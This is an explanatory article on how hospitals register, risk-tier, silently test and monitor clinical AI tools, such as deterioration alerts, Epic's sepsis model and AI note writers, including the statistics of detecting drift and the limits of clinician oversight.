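| Purpose | Warn that an adult ward patient may deteriorate within 24 hours |
| Intended users | Nurses in charge, rapid-response team |
| Conditions of use | Adult wards only; not intensive care, maternity or end-of-life care |
| Tool owner | Doctor who leads the rapid-response team |
| Technology owner | IT analyst |
| Manufacturer and version | Company, version number, date of installation |
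| Data inputs | Vital signs, laboratory results, age |
| Known risks | False alarms; late alerts when staff enter vital signs late |
| Status and risk tier | In silent run; high |
| Monitoring | Date and result of the last measurement |

The IT analyst writes the entry, the tool owner confirms it, and the chair of the stewardship group is responsible for the whole inventory. IT staff can enforce registration by refusing to connect any tool that has no entry.

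Registration misses AI tools that people don't realise they are using. A manufacturer can add an AI function to a product the hospital already owns without the purchasing department seeing a new contract. The IT analyst therefore has to search contracts, the record system's list of active models and scoring rules, release notes from recent software updates, and network logs for visits to public chatbots. A nurse from the stewardship group can then visit the wards and ask which software scores, sorts, suggests or writes anything. The nurse will probably find more tools this way than by asking "Do you use AI?", because ward staff may think of a risk score as just another number on the chart.

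Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many tools both missed. Suppose the analyst's search finds 60 tools, the ward visits find 50, and 40 appear in both. The ward visits found two-thirds of the analyst's tools. If the 50 tools they found are also two-thirds of all the tools in the hospital, the total is about 75. The two searches found 70 between them, so about five are still unlisted. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches would miss a chatbot on a doctor's own phone.

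### Sorting tools by risk

A hospital with 100 tools can't study each closely. Joyce and colleagues want the depth of review to depend on how likely a safety event is and how severe it could be. For low-risk tools, they accept user feedback and occasional qualitative reviews. A hospital could use three tiers of review, though Joyce and colleagues don't define fixed tiers.

| Tier | Tools | Before use | In use |
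|---|---|---|---|
| High | Can change urgent treatment, or act before a clinician checks the output | Silent run, full monitoring plan | Monthly statistics, checks on patient groups |
| Middle | Produce output that a clinician checks before it affects care | Test on local cases | Regular review of a sample |
| Low | Have no direct effect on treatment, such as staff rostering | Check of documents | User feedback, yearly review |

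The deployment team proposes a tier, and the reviewers from the stewardship group can change it. At first, the tier should depend on how severe a failure would be, because nobody knows how likely one is until the hospital has measured the tool. The tool can move to a lower tier later if its measured performance stays good.

Clinicians tend to trust automated output too readily (automation bias), so having a clinician check a tool's output is a fairly weak reason to put the tool in the middle tier. Joyce and colleagues also advise hospitals to treat language models used in or near clinical work as a source of meaningful risk. A note-writing tool that also drafts medication lists might therefore belong in the high tier.

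### The silent run

Tests on old records can't replace a silent run, in which the model uses live data but clinicians don't see its results. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that tests on old records don't show whether the data a model needs are available at the moment of care. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at 2 p.m. and enters it at 5 p.m., researchers who use the earlier time will test the model as if it had the reading three hours before it was available.

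Before the silent run starts, the tool owner has to define the event that the alert should predict. In this example, the event is an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected death on the ward. An alert counts as correct if it fires between one and 24 hours before the event, and only the first alert in each admission counts. The technology owner then runs the alert silently for six months. In an average month the hospital has 2,000 admissions and 100 events, and the alert flags 280 patients, 70 of whom have an event. Its sensitivity is therefore 70% (70 of 100 events), and its positive predictive value is 25% (70 of 280 flagged patients).

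The definition of sepsis matters a great deal when measuring a prediction model's performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run, in which clinicians saw none of the scores, at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. The run covered 198,494 hospital encounters between March and August 2024. The model was the second version of a sepsis score from Epic, a US company that sells electronic record systems, and it produced a score every 15 minutes.

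The team judged the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under the international consensus definition (Sepsis-3), and 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance. A manufacturer could truthfully quote any of these figures, which is a good reason to choose the definition before anyone sees the results.

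Whether alerts are counted per hospital stay or per score makes an even larger difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the same version of the Epic score at four US health systems. When they counted each hospital stay once, positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. When they counted every score separately and asked whether sepsis began within four hours, it was between 2% and 4%. The per-stay figure is suited to deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list, but a nurse who has to answer each page needs the per-score figure.

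The silent run also helps the tool owner and the senior ward nurse choose the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 80 of the 100 events instead of 70, but raise the number of alerts from 280 to 500. That is 22 more alerts for each extra event caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how long a nurse takes to answer an alert and what else the nurse would be doing.

### The monitoring plan

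The tool owner and technology owner often get little material from the manufacturer to use in writing the monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the FDA. A usable plan specifies how often each measure is checked, what its acceptable limit is, and who reads the results.

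| Measure | Interval | Limit | Who calculates it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly scores missing | Daily | Above 5% | Automatic check | Technology owner |
| Number of alerts | Weekly | Below 41 or above 89; about 65 expected | Technology owner | Tool owner |
| Sensitivity | Monthly | Three standard errors from 70%: with 100 events, 56 or fewer flagged, or 84 or more | Technology owner | Tool owner |
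| Positive predictive value | Monthly | Below 17% or above 33% | Technology owner | Tool owner |
| Alerts followed by a bedside check within 30 minutes | Monthly | Below 80% | Technology owner | Tool owner, ward managers |
| Sensitivity in each patient group | When the group reaches 84 events | Below 55% | Data scientist | Stewardship group |

The limits of 5% and 80% are judgements about what the wards can tolerate, and the others come from the silent run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests further signals, such as clusters of cases in which clinicians override the tool, IT support requests and changes in processing time. It assigns senior clinicians and safety teams to interpret these signals and distinguish random variation from drift. In addition to the weekly or monthly reviews, it includes reviews after incidents, sudden shifts and software updates.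 Without these, a tool updated on the second of the month could run badly for four weeks before anyone calculates its sensitivity.

Intervals can also change over time. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes revalidating a device less often as its results prove stable, which would free staff for newer tools. For the deterioration alert, a hospital could reasonably go from monthly to quarterly checks after two years of stable results, and back to monthly after any update.

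### Telling a real fall from chance

Suppose that in the fourth month of use the alert flags only 55 of the month's 100 events. Some variation is normal, and the standard error measures how much to expect. For a true sensitivity of 70% and 100 events, it is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. The observed 55% is about 3.3 standard errors below 70%. If the tool still worked as before, a figure this low would occur only about once in a thousand months, so the tool owner should start an investigation.

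This calculation treats the 70% as exact, although it is an estimate from the 600 events of the silent run. If the data scientist allows for the uncertainty in that estimate, the fall is 3.0 standard errors, which still reaches the limit. After a silent run of only one month, it would have been 2.3 standard errors, short of the limit. A longer silent run delays the launch but makes every later comparison more reliable.

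A limit of three standard errors also misses some real drops in sensitivity. If sensitivity has fallen permanently to 55%, the monthly count reaches the limit about 60% of the time, and the chance of at least one signal in two months is about 85%. A smaller drop, from 70% to 65%, reaches three standard errors only after about 756 events, or seven and a half months. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up the shortfall from month to month, can reveal a small but steady decline sooner. Factories developed many of these charts, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions that industrial data are far more uniform than hospital data. Flu seasons and staff changes may push an alert's results past the limit more often than the formula predicts.

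Small groups of patients are even harder to monitor. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting such failures, warns that overall accuracy can stay stable while a system underperforms for certain ethnic groups. If one group has 10 events a month, the same fall from 70% to 55% would equal three standard errors only after 84 events, or more than eight months, and even then the observed figure would pass the limit only about half the time. With a limit of two standard errors, the hospital would need about 37 events, or nearly four months, but would get more false alarms. Combining data with other hospitals that use the same version would be better. Patients and ethicists should also have a say in which differences between groups the hospital counts as unfair.

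False alarms add up across an inventory. A hospital that checks three measures every month for each of 100 tools makes 3,600 checks a year. A stable measure falls more than three standard errors from its expected value, in either direction, about 0.27% of the time, which gives about 10 false alarms a year. Limits of two standard errors would give about 160, and a small stewardship group would soon stop investigating them. Sorting tools by risk also makes the remaining signals more credible, because if only 20 high-risk tools get monthly statistics, the three-standard-error limit gives about two false alarms a year.

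### When good treatment makes an alert look bad

The hospital bought the alert to change what happens to patients, but all these calculations assume that it doesn't. Suppose the model works as well as it did in the silent run. Without treatment, 100 patients a month would deteriorate, and the alert flags 70 of them. The rapid-response team reaches those 70 early and prevents 35 of the events. The records now show 35 events among flagged patients and 30 among the rest. Observed sensitivity is 35 out of 65, or 54%, and positive predictive value has fallen from 25% to 12.5%.

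Positive predictive value falls by almost five standard errors, far outside the limit. Sensitivity stays just inside its limit in the first month, because 65 events give a larger standard error than 100, but it is well outside it when the technology owner combines two months of data. A stewardship group that trusted these figures might withdraw an alert that was preventing 35 deteriorations a month.

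*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows the same effect by simulating extra treatment in the data behind a published model. In another simulation, the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points while the model stayed the same. Observed sensitivity was then wrong by about 40% of its true value, and positive predictive value by about 65%.

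*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still distinguish well between high and low risk. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients do badly, and the prediction appears correct. A stable AUC, a measure of how well the model separates high from low risk, is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe once people act on its predictions.

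#### Process measures

The easiest remedy is to measure the response to the alert: how often the page arrives, how soon a nurse checks the patient, and how often the rapid-response team changes the treatment. These figures are available within days and need no outcome data. Collecting them takes some work on the logging system and usually counts as routine quality improvement, which does not normally need research ethics review. The figures show whether the alert leads to action, but not whether it picks the right patients, since a team can respond promptly to an alert for a patient who did not need one.

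Hospital-wide outcomes don't reliably show how well a model performs either. Ansari and colleagues explain that outcomes might fail to improve because clinicians distrust the model or have no effective treatment, and might improve because of the season or other changes in practice.

The number of events among unflagged patients is more useful. Ansari and colleagues prove that treatment does not distort negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. In the example, 30 of the 1,720 unflagged patients deteriorate each month, whether or not treatment of the flagged patients succeeds. If the model gets worse and flags only 55 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, the number of unflagged patients who deteriorate rises to 45. The technology owner can therefore use a figure the hospital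 already has to compare the two explanations. Two months of data would usually be enough, although an influx of sicker patients could also raise the number.

#### Withheld alerts

The hospital could also withhold the alert for a random sample of patients, whose outcomes would show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on it. This is the most direct method, but it leaves some patients without treatment that would have helped them. If the hospital withholds 10% of alerts, 28 flagged patients a month get no page. Seven of them will deteriorate, and treatment would have prevented three or four of those events. The withheld group has only 10 events a month, so a fall from 70% to 55% again takes more than eight months to reach the limit. By then, about 29 preventable events would have occurred.

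Ansari and colleagues describe this arrangement as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, and note that it raises an ethical problem once the alert is part of standard care. A research ethics committee should review any such plan. The best time to randomise is probably at launch, when the hospital doesn't yet know whether the alert helps and can't start it on every ward at once. Randomising the order in which wards receive the alert would provide a comparison without taking it away from anyone who already relies on it.

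#### Causal estimates

Ansari and colleagues propose calculating how many events would have happened without the alert. The calculation uses how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk and how many more patients receive it because of the alert. Suppose early review by the rapid-response team lowers the average flagged patient's risk by 12.5 percentage points, and an additional 14% of all admissions get an early review because of the alert. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 1.75 percentage points across all admissions.

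The observed event rate is 65 out of 2,000, or 3.25%. Adding back 1.75 points gives 5%, the rate without the alert. Unflagged patients with an event make up 1.5% of admissions, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 5, or 70%, which matches the silent run. The alert flags 14% of admissions, so adding back the 1.75 points raises positive predictive value by 1.75 ÷ 14, or 12.5 points, from the observed 12.5% back to 25%.

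The hard part of the calculation is estimating the treatment's effect. Doctors treat sicker patients first, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look harmful. Somebody has to list every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can prove that the list is complete. The hospital would need a statistician who knows causal methods and a clinician who knows how ward staff decide whom to treat. The analysis uses only existing records, so it puts no patient at risk, but a hospital that wants to publish the results usually needs ethical approval or a waiver.

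So far, the method has recovered the true figures in simulations, which Ansari and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint. It covers only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, whereas the deterioration alert produces a new score every hour. For now, a 300-bed hospital would do better to rely on process measures and the count of unflagged events, and leave causal estimates to university hospitals.

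### Late and missing outcomes

The technology owner can calculate sensitivity only after learning who deteriorated. An unplanned transfer to intensive care appears in the records the same day, but death within 30 days takes a month to establish, and longer if the patient goes home or moves to another hospital. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as well. For example, a hospital can check how well its 30-day survival model predicts survival at five days. This shortens the delay but works only if the two outcomes are correlated.

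Some outcomes never reach the records. Suppose staff look closely at flagged patients and record all 70 events among them, but record only 20 of the 30 events among the others. Sensitivity then appears to be 78% (70 of 90) when it is actually 70% (70 of 100). Every few months, a clinician should read the notes of a random sample of unflagged patients to estimate how many events the records miss. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patient records to check their automatic definitions, which is enough to find a large error but too few to measure a small one.

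Other checks need no outcomes. The technology owner can compare this month's inputs with those of the silent run and might find that lactate results have stopped arriving from one laboratory. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. This is useful because one can happen without the other. For example, a new ward for younger patients changes the data but may leave the alert as accurate as before. They also recommend tests that need few confirmed outcomes, which would suit hospitals where a clinician has to confirm each case by hand.

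*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI tools that read medical images. It flags low-confidence results as the tool produces them, so a radiologist can examine those scans more closely. The hospital still needs confirmed diagnoses to find out whether the high-confidence results are correct.

### What happened with the Epic Sepsis Model

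Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis score before outside researchers tested it on a large scale. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

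The researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). At that setting, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Alerts are meant for patients like these, whose doctors have not yet acted.

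The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the researchers' explanation of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and services, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The researchers excluded scores recorded after doctors had recognised it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, which he considered less meaningful to patients and health systems. He also put the positive predictive value at 12%, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

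The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests for sepsis. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

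Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression formula with fixed weights, and each hospital can now train it on its own patients' data. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which the company said did not exist when it developed the first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. These changes address much of the 2021 criticism, although a hospital with few sepsis cases has less data to train on.

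| Study | Version | Hospital stays or visits | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021) | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60%, set by the researchers | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60%, set by the researchers | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues (2026), Sepsis-3 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

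The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions scored the same patients. The second version did better at all four health systems. The other rows use different definitions and thresholds. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few. At Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because they developed within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the score then.

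The 2026 study began after the new version had gone live. This creates a different problem from the one in the deterioration example. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders cultures and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can turn a false alarm into a recorded case, making the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

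Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A stewardship group couldn't tell which version it has from an inventory that lists only "Epic sepsis alert". *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers several of Epic's models, including its deterioration index, and finds that they generally performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

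### Note writers and other generative tools

A tool that writes clinical notes has no threshold and predicts no event, so sensitivity to a later outcome doesn't apply. Its errors include hallucinations, omitted allergies and wrong doses. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add that the output of language models varies with the prompt and the context. Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, writes that predictive tools need attention to calibration, thresholds, drift and alert burden. For generative tools, Ko emphasises clear limits on the task, statements that staff can trace to a source, version management, human verification and restrictions on what the tool may write into the record.

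#### Sampled human review

Somebody has to compare a sample of notes with what the doctor and patient said. Suppose the hospital's AI note writer drafts 10,000 notes a month, and two clinicians from the stewardship group check a random 200 against the recordings. They agree in advance on what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis. They find serious errors in eight notes, or 4%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. Even if they had found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 notes with serious errors a month.

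Reviewers need the recording because they can't tell from the note alone that it omits a patient's chest pain. The hospital therefore has to keep recordings, with patients' permission, until the review is done, or have a reviewer listen in on some consultations. It should also check both the tool's draft, to see how often the tool makes mistakes, and the note the doctor signed, to see how many of those mistakes the doctor missed.

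Records of doctors' edits are easier to collect, but if doctors change less each month, the drafts may be improving or the doctors may be reading them less carefully. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up and thumbs-down button for outputs that seem inaccurate or strange. Such feedback can quickly reveal a new kind of error, but it can't measure the error rate, since a doctor who overlooks a mistake won't report it.

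#### Automated graders and their errors

Clinicians can't read 10,000 notes a month, so a hospital might have another language model compare every note with its transcript. Joyce and colleagues list "AI checking AI" as one possible way to monitor a tool, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes combining automated graders with benchmarks and expert evaluation. The grader makes errors too, and when faulty notes are rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber the faulty notes it correctly flags.

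Suppose 4% of 10,000 notes are faulty, and the grader catches 80% of the faulty notes but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 320 of the 400 faulty notes and 960 of the 9,600 sound ones, so only a quarter of its 1,280 flags are correct. The share of notes flagged is 12.8%, more than three times the true error rate. The data scientist can correct this figure by subtracting the false-flag rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate: (12.8 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 4%.

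The correction works only if the hospital knows both rates, and the catch rate is difficult to measure. In this example, 80 of the 8,720 notes that the grader passed are faulty, so a clinician who read 100 of them would expect to find about one. The hospital might have to plant known errors in test notes to learn what the grader misses, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the grader and the note writer use the same underlying model, the grader could also miss the kinds of error that the writer makes, and a low error count would then be falsely reassuring.

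An automated grader is therefore more useful for finding notes that a clinician should read than for estimating the error rate. It can also reveal a sudden change. If it flags 13% of notes for six months and then 20%, something has changed in the notes, the consultations or the grader.

#### Version changes

A risk score often drifts gradually, but a note-writing tool can change overnight when the manufacturer replaces its model. Joyce and colleagues accept that such a change may require a new review. The hospital should ask for a contract term requiring notice of these changes, and have the version number stored with every note. Otherwise a monthly sample may mix two versions, and good notes from the old version could hide problems with the new one.

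The technology owner can also keep a fixed set of perhaps 100 recorded consultations, used with permission, and run each new version on them before it reaches doctors. The set should include difficult cases, such as strong accents, an interpreter, two relatives talking at once, or a drug name that sounds like another. Clinicians then compare the old and new notes for the same consultation without knowing which is which. This needs far fewer notes than two separate random samples, because every difference comes from the software, not the patients. The manufacturer should not have access to the set, or the next version might improve on these 100 consultations but not on others.

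*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* divides the continuing work between developers, who track drift and system stability, and the organisations that use a professional tool, which evaluate its safety in their clinical workflow. It also says that complaints and serious incidents are not enough on their own to base monitoring on. For the note writer, the manufacturer would test each release across many customers, while the hospital would keep its own sample of notes, its test consultations and the right to stay on the old version until it has read the results.

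## What clinicians report and what happens when a tool goes wrong

A monitoring plan covers only the faults its writers thought of, and ward staff often notice the others first. Suppose the deterioration alert flags a patient two hours before a transfer to intensive care. The hospital counts the alert as correct because it came between one and 24 hours before the transfer. But the nurse had already called the rapid-response team an hour before the alert arrived, and knows it was useless. If this happens often, the alert can keep its sensitivity of 70% while helping hardly any patients.

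Staff also see odd outputs that a monthly average hides, such as a draft note that attributes an interpreter's words to the patient. They know how a ward works around a tool. For example, a nurse may acknowledge every page to stop the pager ringing, and the log then shows a prompt response each time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a "silent override", in which clinicians learn to ignore recommendations they have found unreliable.

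Even recorded overrides are hard to interpret. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review of 50 studies, found override rates between 12% and 38% in the four studies that reported them. With a positive predictive value of 25%, a nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss three out of four pages from the deterioration alert, because those patients would not deteriorate. A low override rate, like a low rate of doctors' edits to draft notes, can mean that the tool is good or that its users are inattentive, and somebody has to ask the staff to find out which.

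For note-writing tools, clinicians may be the main source of information about errors. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial that followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. Another trial, with 238 physicians, found occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them.

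Clinicians are much worse at noticing something that fails to happen. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm prompts oncologists to discuss end-of-life preferences with patients at high risk of dying. Its predictions got seven percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation. A routine technical check revealed the problem, which oncologists had no reason to report because they don't expect a prompt for any particular patient.

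### Reporting routes

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals include AI reports in their existing safety-reporting systems. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its usual form, so staff don't need to find a second system to report a problem and reviewers don't need to search for the AI-related reports. Duke's portfolio includes more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

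A feedback button next to the output suits smaller complaints. It's especially useful where clinicians write their own instructions for a language model, because no committee can examine them all. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform that searches and summarises patient records. Staff ran 752 saved tasks a total of 15,322 times, an average of about 20 times each, and only two had completed central review for use across the organisation. The paper recommends letting staff write tasks freely, logging everything, reviewing a task more closely as more staff use it, and taking error reports at the point of use. That seems a sensible division of effort, though the study covers one health system and only 29 days of use after everyone gained access.

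Someone who understands the tool then has to read the reports. Some health systems require a member of the governance staff, or an AI expert on the patient-safety team, to review every report that might involve clinical AI. The most serious events go to the stewardship group and, if necessary, to senior leaders. Duke keeps concerns that are not safety events, such as poor usability or unfairness, in a separate central record. Its dashboards show both safety events and these other concerns by tool, place and severity, adjusted for volume.

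*Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*, a *JAMA* commentary by Sittig and Singh (2024), also calls for health systems to test tools on local data and set up a committee with AI experts. Medical Dialogues' *Recommendations for Safe Implementation of AI in Real World Clinical Setting* lists their other recommendations, including training clinicians in the risks, telling patients when AI is part of a decision about their care, and having a procedure to switch off a faulty system and return to manual work. Training and openness with patients should both produce more reports. The recommendations are based on expert opinion, literature reviews and experience with health IT, according to UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA*. They are therefore informed advice rather than the result of comparing hospitals.

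### Why reports stay few

Many staff don't know that a score or a suggestion comes from AI, so they have no reason to tick the flag. Patients and families are often the first to detect other kinds of harm, but Joyce and colleagues note that hospital AI tools are largely invisible to them. When a patient deteriorates and no alert comes, whoever files the report may well blame staffing or a slow handover. An error that a tool makes every time is also easy to miss, because staff come to regard it as normal.

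These losses multiply. Suppose a fault keeps the alert silent for 25 patients in a month who go on to deteriorate. If staff realise in half of these cases that a warning should have come, suspect the software in half of those, and report a fifth of the cases where they suspect it, the hospital receives about one report that month. At that rate, a stewardship group that acts only after three similar reports would take more than two months to respond.

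Fear of liability may reduce the number of reports further. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI safety. Within a hospital, *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, proposes counting AI-related incident and near-miss reports each quarter, along with the time it takes to reduce the hazard. A higher count after a training course probably reflects more reporting by staff rather than worse tools. The time to reduce the hazard is more informative if the hospital measures it from when the fault began rather than from the first report.

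### The individual clinician as a safeguard

Hospitals often rely on a trained professional to check each output, known as having a "human in the loop". Baydili and colleagues consider this insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect the errors, have no time to look for them, or face too many outputs. All three can easily apply to a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* adds that clinicians may have to answer for text they didn't fully produce, and that they may miss shifts of emphasis as well as omissions.

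Hospital executives have begun to acknowledge this. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* describes a panel where Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said physicians increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, said "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms". These are opinions from a conference, but both men run these systems, and their jobs would be easier if human checks worked.

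Researchers can measure automation bias by giving doctors the same cases with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. Suppose the doctors get 80% of cases right unaided, 90% with a correct suggestion and 60% with a wrong one. If the tool is right 90% of the time, doctors who use it get 87% of cases right. If drift reduces the tool's accuracy to 60%, they get 78% right, which is worse than working without it. With these figures, the tool must be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve doctors' accuracy. Doctors still correct many of the tool's errors, but a hospital that relied on them alone could miss the point at which the tool started making their decisions worse.

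A hospital could run such a test during training, using old cases with planted errors. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that, for about one consultation in 20, clinicians write or dictate their own short note before they read the AI's draft. A doctor who reads the draft first may not remember what it left out.

Agreement between clinician and tool can also mislead. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour the tool's conclusion when it matches the clinician's first impression. The match makes the clinician more confident but doesn't prompt a second look.

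The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Price's argument that rushed working conditions leave little room for careful oversight, particularly where funding is short. He wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continuing support. For the deterioration alert, the nurse in charge could be responsible for checking the patient after a page and reporting any score that doesn't fit what the nurse sees. The data scientist would still judge whether the model has drifted.

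### The clinical team as overseer

Clinicians rarely make important decisions alone, and Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, argue that oversight of AI should take account of this. They use the example of the National Health Service in England and Wales, where consultants ask junior doctors to explain their recommendations and specialists from several disciplines meet to agree on treatment. Each professional keeps some responsibility for their part of a joint decision.

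A risk score fits awkwardly into this arrangement because it usually comes without the explanation or admission of uncertainty that a consultant can get from a junior doctor. Morgan and colleagues suggest that data scientists in senior positions could help clinicians scrutinise AI systems at team meetings. They also report that the health service has struggled to keep such people, partly because it pays them on administrative and clerical grades.

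Teams also have weaknesses. Junior staff may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and they may be less able to oversee software later if it takes over the tasks through which they learn to judge cases. Extra people help only if they judge independently. If two clinicians each miss 40% of a tool's errors, the pair misses 16% when they judge independently and 40% when the second follows the first. With the deterioration alert, one remedy would be to ask the bedside nurse for an opinion before anyone mentions the score, and to let that nurse call the rapid-response team whatever the score is.

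Morgan and colleagues offer a conceptual sketch based mainly on existing literature, so they can't say how many more errors a team would catch than a lone doctor. The case for a team is still stronger, because a hospital can arrange for at least one person to form a view without the tool.

### What 12 deployment studies left out

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The reviewers responded with a six-point checklist that covers design through maintenance.

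The finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". A paper about a deployment usually concentrates on the model and its results, and may not mention that the hospital has a committee, a reporting form or a named owner. Yesil's article also doesn't name the review or explain how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of such papers, the true share that describe a mechanism could be as high as about 22%. Finding out what hospitals do would require asking them and looking at their records.

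*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a study of NHS providers, retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments. At launch, the work on procurement and information governance was more complete than the work on staff readiness, local validation, monitoring and rules for stopping the tool. Staff often had no clear way to raise a disagreement with the AI. The study covered only two deployments and didn't test whether different assessors would give the same ratings. The pattern is still plausible, because a hospital has to complete procurement before it can use a tool but can start using it without deciding when to stop.

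The research offers limited guidance on those rules. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists which measures should trigger action as a question for future studies.

### A renamed laboratory field

A tool can fail even when nobody has changed it. Baydili and colleagues mention changes in coding systems and in data from other software, and *Human-AI collaborative generative AI for comfortable care* lists unannounced updates to the record system among the causes of failure.

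Suppose the 300-bed hospital updates its record system, and the update renames the field for lactate results. The deterioration alert finds nothing under the old name and substitutes a normal value. It still produces a score every hour, so the daily check for missing scores shows no problem. But some very sick patients now get low scores. Alerts fall from about 65 a week to about 39. Of the 100 patients a month who would otherwise deteriorate, the alert would flag 45 instead of 70.

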